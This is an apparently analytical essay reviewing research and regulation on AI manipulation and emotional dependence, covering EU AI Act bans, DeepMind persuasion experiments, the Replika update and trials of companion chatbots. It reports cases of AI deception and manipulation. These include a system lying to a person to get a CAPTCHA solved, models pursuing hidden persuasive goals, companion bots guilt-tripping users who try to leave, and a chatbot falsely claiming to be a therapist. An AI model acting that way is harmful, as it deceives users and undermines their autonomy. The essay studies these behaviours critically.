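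Gabriel and colleagues give no weights to these six features. They can defend this by pointing out that context matters too much for a formula. But without weights, two conscientious reviewers could agree on every fact about the road markings and still disagree about whether the concealment outweighs the lives saved.

### Seven mechanisms

The chapter next describes seven mechanisms through which assistants "could, in theory" influence people. Two of them, perceived trustworthiness and perceived knowledgeability, depend on how the user sees the assistant. The evidence for these two comes largely from studies of human speakers, who are more convincing when they seem honest and expert, and the chapter leaves open whether this carries over to machines. According to the chapter, people are likely to overestimate what an assistant knows, partly because it can switch so easily between styles of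 language.

The third mechanism, personalisation, builds on this. The more users disclose, the better the answers fit them, and the more they may trust the system. The fourth is the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which include poor housing and low income as well as anxiety and low self-esteem. The fifth is false information, because a model can make a persuasive case from invented facts.

The sixth is lack of transparency, which the report illustrates with an actual AI system. A chatbot needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It manipulated a person into solving the puzzle, after reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. This example would fit equally well under deception.

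The seventh mechanism is pressure combined with appeals to emotion, such as flattery, guilt-tripping and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions). Several of these tactics come from the 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues.

Most of the mechanisms serve both honest and dishonest influence. Patients follow a good doctor's advice partly because the doctor seems trustworthy and knowledgeable, and a quack relies on giving the same impression. If evaluators find that users trust an assistant, they have learned how much it could influence those users, but not how it uses that influence.

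### What the mitigations cost

Gabriel and colleagues group their remedies by mechanism. They use six groups for the seven mechanisms because they put the remedies for personalisation under trustworthiness.

To keep users' trust in an assistant proportionate, developers could stop it from using phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", give it a voice that doesn't sound human, and limit its memory. The 2024 report acknowledges that limiting memory also makes an assistant less useful. For example, a user with a nut allergy would have to mention it every time they asked for a recipe, and might forget.

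For vulnerable users, the 2024 report proposes age checks, a default "safe mode" that avoids high-risk topics, reminders to take a break, and continuous monitoring of conversations for signs such as a mention of suicide, so that the system can point the person to a hotline. This could save lives, but it carries two risks that the chapter doesn't discuss. A system that can recognise vulnerable people has the same ability that made the online casino dangerous, and how that ability is used depends on who controls the system. Monitoring also means scanning intimate conversations, which is in tension with the chapter's own concern for privacy.

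The remedies for lack of transparency include training an assistant to say when and how it is trying to influence the user, or to show its reasoning so that the user gets a "plausible rationale" for a recommendation, though this may not be the real one. Transparency also may not stop the influence, since Klenk's marketing expert understood the advertisements perfectly and they still affected her. Disclosure at least gives people grounds to complain or to switch to another product.

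The 2024 report also mentions techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings, which might one day yield a lie detector or a manipulation detector. It describes this as an ambitious goal at an early stage. Its main recommendation is more research.

### The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some practices. The 2024 report quotes a version that the European Parliament approved in 2023, before the law was final.

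The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), changed little after that. It applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be "reasonably likely" to cause it, where the draft had only "likely".

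The draft of the companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), covered any vulnerability, including known or predicted personality traits, but the final text covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Gabriel and colleagues had cited research arguing that most measurable psychological differences can be exploited, and the final text leaves out most of those differences. The casino's customers, for example, would not be protected just for being prone to gambling.

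The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) are the fullest official interpretation of both bans. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines help somewhat with the casino problem. The Commission says that exploiting loneliness falls outside Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, but may fall under the ban on manipulation. The same reasoning could extend to compulsive gambling.

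The Commission describes manipulation much as the 2024 report does, with similar qualifications. It says manipulation involves covert techniques "in most cases" and "often" aims to benefit the manipulator. On covertness, the Commission agrees with Klenk, reading the ban as covering influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, instead presents the ban as aimed at systems that manipulate people without their noticing.

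Under the Commission's interpretation of "purposefully", the ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate people. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training that rewards it for human approval. In one of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the fitness assistant, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively, without rest or water, until someone has a heart attack. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" does not count if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but good intentions are no defence without them.

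The ban in Article 5 differs most from the 2024 report in requiring significant harm. Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally qualify, so a fitness assistant whose user pulls a muscle would probably be legal. The sponsored ready meal would fall far below the threshold. The Commission also concludes that the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the discomfort. In the chapter's terms, that chatbot manipulates its users, though this may be permissible.

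The Commission says that a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques "is not manipulative" if it is transparent and its users freely agree to it. On a non-moralised account of manipulation, by contrast, consent might make the system acceptable without changing what it does to people's minds.

They also differ on exploitation. For Gabriel and colleagues, the water seller exploits the thirsty traveller even though the traveller ends up better off. The Commission defines exploitation as making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way, and Article 5 also requires the harm to be significant. An assistant that charged desperate people outrageous prices for something they needed might therefore not breach Article 5, but it could still break consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm.

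Companies that break the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had found no announced enforcement action, according to an analysis in its *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. Article 5 will also ban systems that generate intimate images without consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) by the Irish law firm William Fry.

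The Act now also deals with manipulation outside Article 5. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most AI assistants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

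## Measuring manipulation: attempts and effects

A company can test whether its assistant manipulates people by examining what the assistant writes or what happens to the people who read it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) makes a corresponding distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the influence itself, when it bypasses a person's reasoning. Outcome harm is any bad result that follows, such as lost money or an injury. Several of the paper's 20 authors also wrote the 2024 report's chapter on influence.

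Either harm can occur without the other. Someone might be given excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal and have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The meal could then make the child seriously ill, even though nothing was wrong with the persuasion. Conversely, an assistant might try to make a user feel guilty about ordering a takeaway, and the user might order it anyway.

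El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by its process, much as the 2024 report does. Under this definition, an attempt counts even if it fails, so a developer can look for manipulation before anyone is harmed. Outcomes are harder to test because no ethics board would let researchers cause significant harm on purpose. Experiments therefore can't directly measure what Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits.

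### An experiment with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind has tried to measure both attempts at manipulation and their effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Laura Weidinger, the lead author of the 2021 taxonomy, is one of the paper's 12 authors. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as always wrong to some degree, which the 2024 report did not, so they can count every attempt as a process harm.

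The study covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read information cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five turns. The cards were one-sided too, so the study compares the chatbot with biased reading material rather than with no material at all.

In both chat conditions the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers told one version to use specific manipulative techniques. They gave the other version the goal but no techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

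Participants then gave their opinion again and received two requests. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra dollar on the investment strategy they had just chosen. In the health task, they could ask to see a health adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

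### Counting the attempts

To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model checked every response in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found them in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from the model given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear and guilt and attacks on an out-group.

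The researchers also simulated conversations, with a language model playing the participant. The rates in these simulations were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%, but they fell to 1.9% when the model's only instruction was to help the participant reach a decision. A model seems to use more of the cues when it has a side to argue, even if it isn't told to use them.

The judging model behind the count was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by academic experts. On a harder set, made up largely of borderline cases, it matched human labels only 57% of the time. Experts also labelled a few of these hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.15 with the judging model and slightly below zero with laypeople.

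Akbulut and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the experts sided with the model, but an agreement score of 0.15 is close to chance. Manipulation experts, ordinary readers and a language model don't seem to agree on whether a borderline sentence is a guilt trip. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too wide to result from bad labelling, but the exact figures are less reliable.

### How far people moved

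The study has two measures of changed opinion. People who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. The others counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 40 to 15. The percentages below are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts.

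| | Cards | Chat, hidden goal only | Chat, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
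| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome after a chat by the odds after reading cards, so 1 means no difference. When the model was told to manipulate, the odds ratio for changing sides was 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. For strengthening a view in finance, it was 4.76.

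Some of the difference between the finance and health results has more to do with the cards than with the chatbot. The finance cards strengthened the views of only 17% of their readers, which left the chatbot more room to outperform them. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, strengthened the views of 58%. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The results therefore don't establish that people are three times as easy to manipulate about money as about sleeping pills.

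Participants' opinions changed more than what they did with their money. Donations and supplement trials rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance, although more people staked their bonus in the finance task. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found that an AI's influence on attitudes can be unrelated to its influence on actions such as signing petitions. A test that measures only opinions may therefore be a poor predictor of what people will do.

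Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they strengthened their views less often but committed themselves more readily. However, these tests pooled all the conditions, apparently including the people who only read cards. The tests therefore show that Indian participants responded differently to the procedure as a whole, but not whether the chatbot itself affected them differently.

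### More attempts without more success

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict whether a model changes people's minds. The best evidence comes from public policy, the only domain where they counted cues in the real conversations. The model told to manipulate used them in more than three times as many responses as the hidden-goal model, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two.

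The health results fit this conclusion less well. The model told to manipulate got 55% of the participants who disagreed with it to change sides, compared with 41% for the hidden-goal model. Nobody counted cues in the health conversations, so it's hard to know why. The instruction may have produced more guilt and fear, or it may just have made the model more appealing to talk to, since participants also rated it as more knowledgeable and more helpful.

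People were less likely to shift in the direction the model argued for in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little.

A definition of manipulation based on process is compatible with all this up to a point, since guilt-tripping a user treats them badly whether or not they give in. But El-Sayed and colleagues and the 2024 report both tie manipulation to a likely effect on the person's decision-making, and a count of cues can't establish that effect because it only records what is in the text. Changes of opinion don't establish it either, because people also change their minds for good reasons. This is why Akbulut and colleagues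 call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Measuring the damage to reasoning would require a different test, such as whether participants could still state the best case for the other side.

More seriously, none of the eight cues covers hiding an aim while arguing for one side. Everyone in the hidden-goal condition talked to a system that did this, and participants in the finance task thought they were trying out an investment platform. This looks a lot like the selective truths of the 2024 report's fitness assistant. On policy, more than 90% of the hidden-goal model's responses contained none of the cues, yet it changed minds about as well as the model told to manipulate. A company that relied on a low cue rate could approve an assistant that steers people very effectively.

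### The power of many claims

The amount of information might explain why people changed their minds, if guilt and fear don't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments dealt with British policy questions. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Many competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

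The AI was more persuasive than all of these groups. On a 100-point scale of agreement, it moved people 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

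The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false.

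This makes it harder to separate manipulation from rational persuasion. A message full of facts looks like an appeal to reason, but nobody can check 37 claims in a 14-minute chat. A reader who takes a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case is using the kind of mental shortcut that manipulators exploit. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether readers did this. Each claim may instead have added a little, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument that mattered to a given person. The same transcript could count as rational persuasion or as manipulation, depending on why it persuaded the reader.

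False claims are easier to identify than guilt trips, and restricting them changes a model's effect on beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies. A rule about process can therefore work when it targets lying, even if counting emotional appeals predicts little about effects.

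### Hidden influence over eight weeks

El-Sayed and colleagues treat AI persuasion as a new kind of risk partly because long interactions allow it to proceed in small steps that people may not notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

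Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

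This is strong evidence that hiding influence does not by itself make it powerful. It is weaker evidence about how persuasive covert arguments are in everyday use, since most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot but might bring up loneliness, money worries or a failing marriage every evening. A one-point effect, if it held across a whole electorate, could still decide a close vote.

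Admitting the intent to persuade doesn't seem to make a persuader much less effective either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling participants that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but removing its facts and counterarguments did. Some preparation may still help, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found. But disclosing when an assistant is trying to influence someone, as the 2024 report proposes, may protect people less than one would hope.

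Most of the effect of a single conversation also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would renew the effect.

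### Persuaders under orders

In all these experiments, the persuasive models had been told to persuade, or at least given a goal. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue a side with models that only provided information. The instruction to argue a side sharply increased persuasion, and models without it had no detectable effect. The 1.9% cue rate in DeepMind's simulated conversations is consistent with this finding.

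That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't address the main worry in the 2022 revision of the taxonomy, that an agent might learn to exploit people's biases in pursuit of some objective. Testing that would mean training a model to keep users engaged, for example, and then checking whether it had learned to exploit their biases. The experiments above are closer to the taxonomy's malicious uses, where a person with a motive writes the instructions.

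Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that even this threat has not yet appeared outside the laboratory, although every campaign and intelligence agency can obtain the technology. That absence should count as some evidence against the threat, but a competent covert campaign would be hard to detect, so a randomised trial like that of Velez and colleagues is better evidence.

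The experiments also measured a narrow range of outcomes: opinions about particular policies, funds, supplements and conspiracy theories, along with a few small payments. A person can come to support a new farm subsidy because they now think it will reduce corruption, without caring any more or less about corruption or farmers. Measuring a lasting change in what someone cares about would require a different questionnaire and probably more than eight weeks. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance, the settings where people confide most, as still to be studied.

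## Emotional dependence on conversational systems

People can come to depend on a chatbot even if it never tries to persuade them of anything. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% of whom did so daily. Far more of these users turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT than to apps built for companionship.

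### Overreliance, attachment and two kinds of dependence

A person can lean on a chatbot in several ways, and each goes wrong differently.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, not a feeling. For example, a programmer overrelies on a chatbot by accepting its code without checking it, and so releasing a program with a security hole. A programmer close to a deadline might do this without liking the chatbot or trusting it much.

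Attachment is a bond that psychologists first described between infants and their caregivers. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, applies psychologists' four signs of attachment to chatbots. Attached people seek closeness, suffer when they lose it, turn to the other for comfort, and gain the confidence to do other things. Someone who tells the same companion about their day every night, and would refuse an equally capable replacement, is attached to it, which is not in itself harmful.

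Suppose this person decides the app costs too much and opens the cancellation page, but pays for another year because they can't face saying goodbye. That is emotional dependence, and the company could raise the price again.

Material dependence is practical and may involve no feeling for the assistant. In the 2024 report's example, a visually impaired person doesn't register for a programme that would help them get around the city because their AI assistant already does this. The assistant may never make a mistake, and the person is in trouble only if the company changes or withdraws it.

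A harder case is a retired man whose wife has died. He talks with a companion chatbot every evening, feels less lonely and sleeps better. Over the following year he stops going to choir practice and rings his sister less often. He isn't overrelying on the chatbot, since he wants company in the evenings and gets it. He is attached to it, but it's difficult to tell from outside whether he depends on it emotionally, and he may not know himself until he tries to stop. It's also unclear whether the chatbot replaced the choir or filled evenings he would have spent alone anyway because of his grief.

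### The chatbot that claimed to be a therapist

Emotional dependence is not among the 21 risks in the 2021 taxonomy. The closest entry concerns people who see a conversational agent as human-like and so rely on it too much. In its sample dialogue, a user feels anxious and sad and thinks they need therapy, or a friend. The agent replies that it is "a fully qualified CBT practitioner" (cognitive behavioural therapy) and asks when the user feels anxious.

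Weidinger and colleagues discuss people using a conversational system as a therapist, but not as a friend. They worry that people will assume a fluent system also has empathy, sound reasoning and a stable identity. Users might then get bad therapy, feel let down, act on the system's output without thinking, or blame the system for its mistakes and overlook the company that built it. Weidinger and colleagues mention companionship agents as a possible future product, but they don't consider what might happen if such an agent were a good companion.

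The explanation of why people respond this way draws on Kim and Sundar (2012), who describe "mindless", or automatic, anthropomorphism. People respond more socially to a more human-like chatbot even though they know it isn't human. For example, someone might apologise to a chatbot for replying late. Kim and Sundar also found that users considered information more credible when it came from human-like chatbots.

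If the response is automatic, telling users that they are talking to a machine may not do much, because they, like the widower, already know it.

The entry on trust comes closer to discussing dependence when it mentions addictive applications and when it compares conversational agents with recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or game to show next. Researchers had found that online video recommendations could "induce excessive use behaviour". Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a conversational agent might do the same if its developers optimised it for similar metrics, leaving users with lower well-being and a sense of wasted time.

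The 2021 taxonomy's account of commercial incentives was a good guess, but it treated the problem as excessive use. People can waste whole evenings on videos without grieving when the platform changes its recommendations. The taxonomy explained why someone might trust a chatbot too much or use it too often, but not why they might miss it if it changed.

### From human-like design to a bond

In *Anthropomorphism*, the tenth chapter of the 2024 report, Akbulut, Rieser and colleagues (2024) describe a path from design to harm. Human-like features lead people to see a system as human-like, which encourages trust and emotional attachment, and these expose people to harm.

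The features range from a name or a realistic voice to sentences such as "I feel lonely when you're not around". Designers add some on purpose, such as the typing icon used in messaging apps. Others come from the training text. According to research that Akbulut and colleagues cite, a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used datasets mention things that would sound human-like coming from a machine, such as crying at a film. A company can therefore build an emotionally expressive chatbot without intending to.

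Loneliness seems to strengthen the tendency to see machines as human. In one experiment, people whom researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as more human. People with the most to gain from an artificial companion may therefore also be the quickest to see it as a person.

Akbulut and colleagues worry about trust that grows out of closeness to a system, though they do not object to trust that matches its abilities. A driver who trusts a navigation app because it usually finds the way has a much better reason than someone who trusts an AI companion's opinion about chest pain because it was kind about their divorce.

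Users had already become attached to simple voice assistants, even though designers had written the assistants' personalities by hand. Those who felt affection for their assistant were reluctant to switch to an equally capable one.

Users who become emotionally dependent on a conversational system may give away secrets, defer to its opinions, or bring it a crisis that it handles badly. They may feel betrayed when a "friend" suddenly produces nonsense. They may also come to feel responsible for the system's supposed well-being, check on it compulsively, and feel guilty when they can't meet its needs. The 2021 taxonomy includes nothing like this last harm, in which a person gives up time and effort to look after a program, even if no information is false and no data is leaked.

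Akbulut and colleagues say that seeing a system as human-like is unlikely to do harm on its own, and that not every human-like feature is dangerous. One remedy they propose is for systems to disclose clearly that they are AI, which they support with an experiment in which people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as AI-generated. But the experiment measured persuasion, so it doesn't show whether a label makes anyone less fond of a companion, and "mindless" anthropomorphism gives some reason to doubt that it does.

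### What makes a relationship with an assistant appropriate

The next chapter of the 2024 report, by Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues, asks when a relationship between a user and an assistant is appropriate. Six months later a companion paper by Manzini and others, *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), presented the same framework at a conference. It starts from four values that people expect of good relationships with each other:

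- Benefit: the relationship does the people in it some good, at least over time.
- Flourishing: it leaves them room to grow into the people they want to be.
- Autonomy: they act on motives of their own, without undue pressure.
- Care: they attend to each other's needs, and the stronger party doesn't abuse its position.

Manzini and colleagues use these values only to rule out certain relationships. They don't describe an ideal relationship with an assistant, because users can reasonably disagree about what that would be. They also point out that the company that develops the system is always a third party to the relationship, and much of what they recommend applies to that company.

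Each value corresponds to a risk, and the first, which conflicts with the value of benefit, is direct emotional or physical harm. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened and insulted users. Later that year, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. Manzini and colleagues note that such output often followed prompts designed to provoke it. The most serious case they cite is that of a man who took his own life in early 2023, apparently after long exchanges with a chatbot about his fears for the environment. The order of events can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

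The second risk is that an assistant limits its user's personal development. Manzini and colleagues quote a user of Luka's companion app Replika who likes having a partner without "baggage, attitude, ego" and without a family to deal with. An assistant that always agrees gives people no reason to question themselves. They might also start to expect the same ease from other people, or retreat from them.

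The third risk is the exploitation of emotional dependence. Manzini and colleagues place attachment on a spectrum, from a child's harmless attachment to a toy to that of people who find it very hard or impossible to part with the technology. They call the more serious forms emotional dependence and see them as a threat to autonomy. Someone who can't bear to lose an assistant may believe or do things because of it that they would otherwise reject. A company could deliberately use this dependence to obtain private data, but a user could also become open to manipulation without anyone intending it.

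Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never try to create emotional dependence, for instance through messages claiming that the assistant missed the user. They also want developers to test for it. They suggest following the professional norms of therapists, who are friendly but keep some emotional distance.

The fourth risk is material dependence without adequate commitment to users' needs, as when a company withdraws the assistant that guides the visually impaired person. The value at stake is care. Manzini and colleagues compare developers with doctors and therapists, who have a duty of care because people in need rely on them, but do not claim that the same legal framework applies. They think a company that discontinues a service should at least take steps to limit the harm to those who depend on it.

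### The Replika update of February 2023

The 2024 report returns several times to what happened when Luka changed its Replika companions. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) reconstruct the events in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

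Manzini and colleagues discuss this case under material dependence because companionship is a core human need. It fits awkwardly there, since they define material dependence as dependence that can't be ended without material loss, and Replika users mostly lost affection. The case does resemble that of the visually impaired user in one way, since in both a company made people depend on it and then changed the product without preparing them.

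De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, recruited on Reddit, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In a related survey, users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet more than the companion. But they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it than by losing a favourite app or car. This difference between mourning and disappointment suggests that they would grieve as if they had lost someone, and not just be annoyed at a worse product.

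The fullest version of this research appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article for Harvard's official news site, reports that the team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: the Replika change and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

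These figures count posts rather than people. Contented users had little reason to post after an update, and forum posts can't establish a diagnosis. Still, the timing makes it hard to argue that people who were already unhappy just happened to use these apps. The ChatGPT result matters more for the 2024 report because it concerns a general assistant that nobody had marketed as a partner. The reaction to OpenAI's update may have been milder partly because OpenAI had announced it in advance, whereas Luka's was abrupt, but the apps differ in too many other ways to be sure.

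Companies have been slow to act on the duty that Manzini and colleagues proposed. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how a companion should end. They expect more endings as laws to protect vulnerable users take effect. The Replika change was a safety measure prompted by concern for children, but it hurt adults in countries where no regulator had asked for it.

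### Is it paternalistic to call dependence a harm?

Adults depend on their partners, friends, therapists and dogs, and few people would call that a harm. It can seem condescending for a researcher at a technology company to list the comfort a lonely person finds in a chatbot as a risk.

Manzini and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that people often depend on each other, and not always equally. But they argue that an assistant has no will or emotions, so a user's disappointment, anger or loss of respect can't affect it as they would affect a person. Someone who takes advantage of a devoted friend risks losing that friend and may be upset by the loss.

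That reply would be stronger if it concentrated on the company. Companies can face sanctions, and Replika users got their companions back after an uproar. But a single user has almost no power over Luka, Replika's maker, and someone in love with a particular companion can't switch to a competitor as they could with a mobile phone contract. A spouse can change too, but Luka can change the companions of two million users overnight on a lawyer's advice.

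The charge of paternalism fits some of the four risks better than others. Two of the risks are *exploiting* emotional dependence and creating material dependence *without adequate commitment*. As worded, both are criticisms of what a company does, and they leave users free to depend on whatever they like. Manzini and colleagues also warn against assistants making decisions for people that conflict with what those people think is good for them.

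The risk to personal development is easier to dispute. The idea that friction with other people builds character comes from virtue ethics, and the Replika user who was glad to avoid a boyfriend's family might reasonably disagree. Manzini and colleagues concede that not everyone has to use an assistant for self-improvement, but they also ask whether assistants should put people's long-term interests above their immediate wishes, and whether pop-up notices should warn adults after long sessions. An adult might find either of these irritating or even objectionable.

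De Freitas, who thinks attachment to an AI can be good for people, proposes a narrower test, which is whether a feature supports users or makes it harder for them to leave. In an audit of five major companion platforms, all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to end a conversation. One message read "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, the companion described grabbing the user's wrist. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample.

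De Freitas suggests that these messages work by making people want to look after the companion as well as be looked after by it. Akbulut and colleagues had already described this false sense of responsibility, but here companies have a commercial motive to create it. Banning such messages would not take away anything users had asked for, except perhaps from those who enjoy the drama.

### Two randomised trials

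The path from human-like design to dependence is a causal claim, and two large trials bear on it. They point in somewhat different directions.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke with ChatGPT in a neutral voice mode, or spoke with it in a more expressive one. They chose their own topics, followed daily personal prompts (what are you most grateful for?), or followed daily impersonal prompts (how did historical events shape modern technology?).

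By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less social, but they chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, which helps, but someone whose marriage broke down halfway through the month might both talk more and become lonelier.

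In the randomized part of the experiment, people who used either voice were less emotionally dependent than people who typed, after adjustment for time spent. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more human-like design doesn't necessarily lead to worse outcomes, which counts against the path described in the 2024 report.

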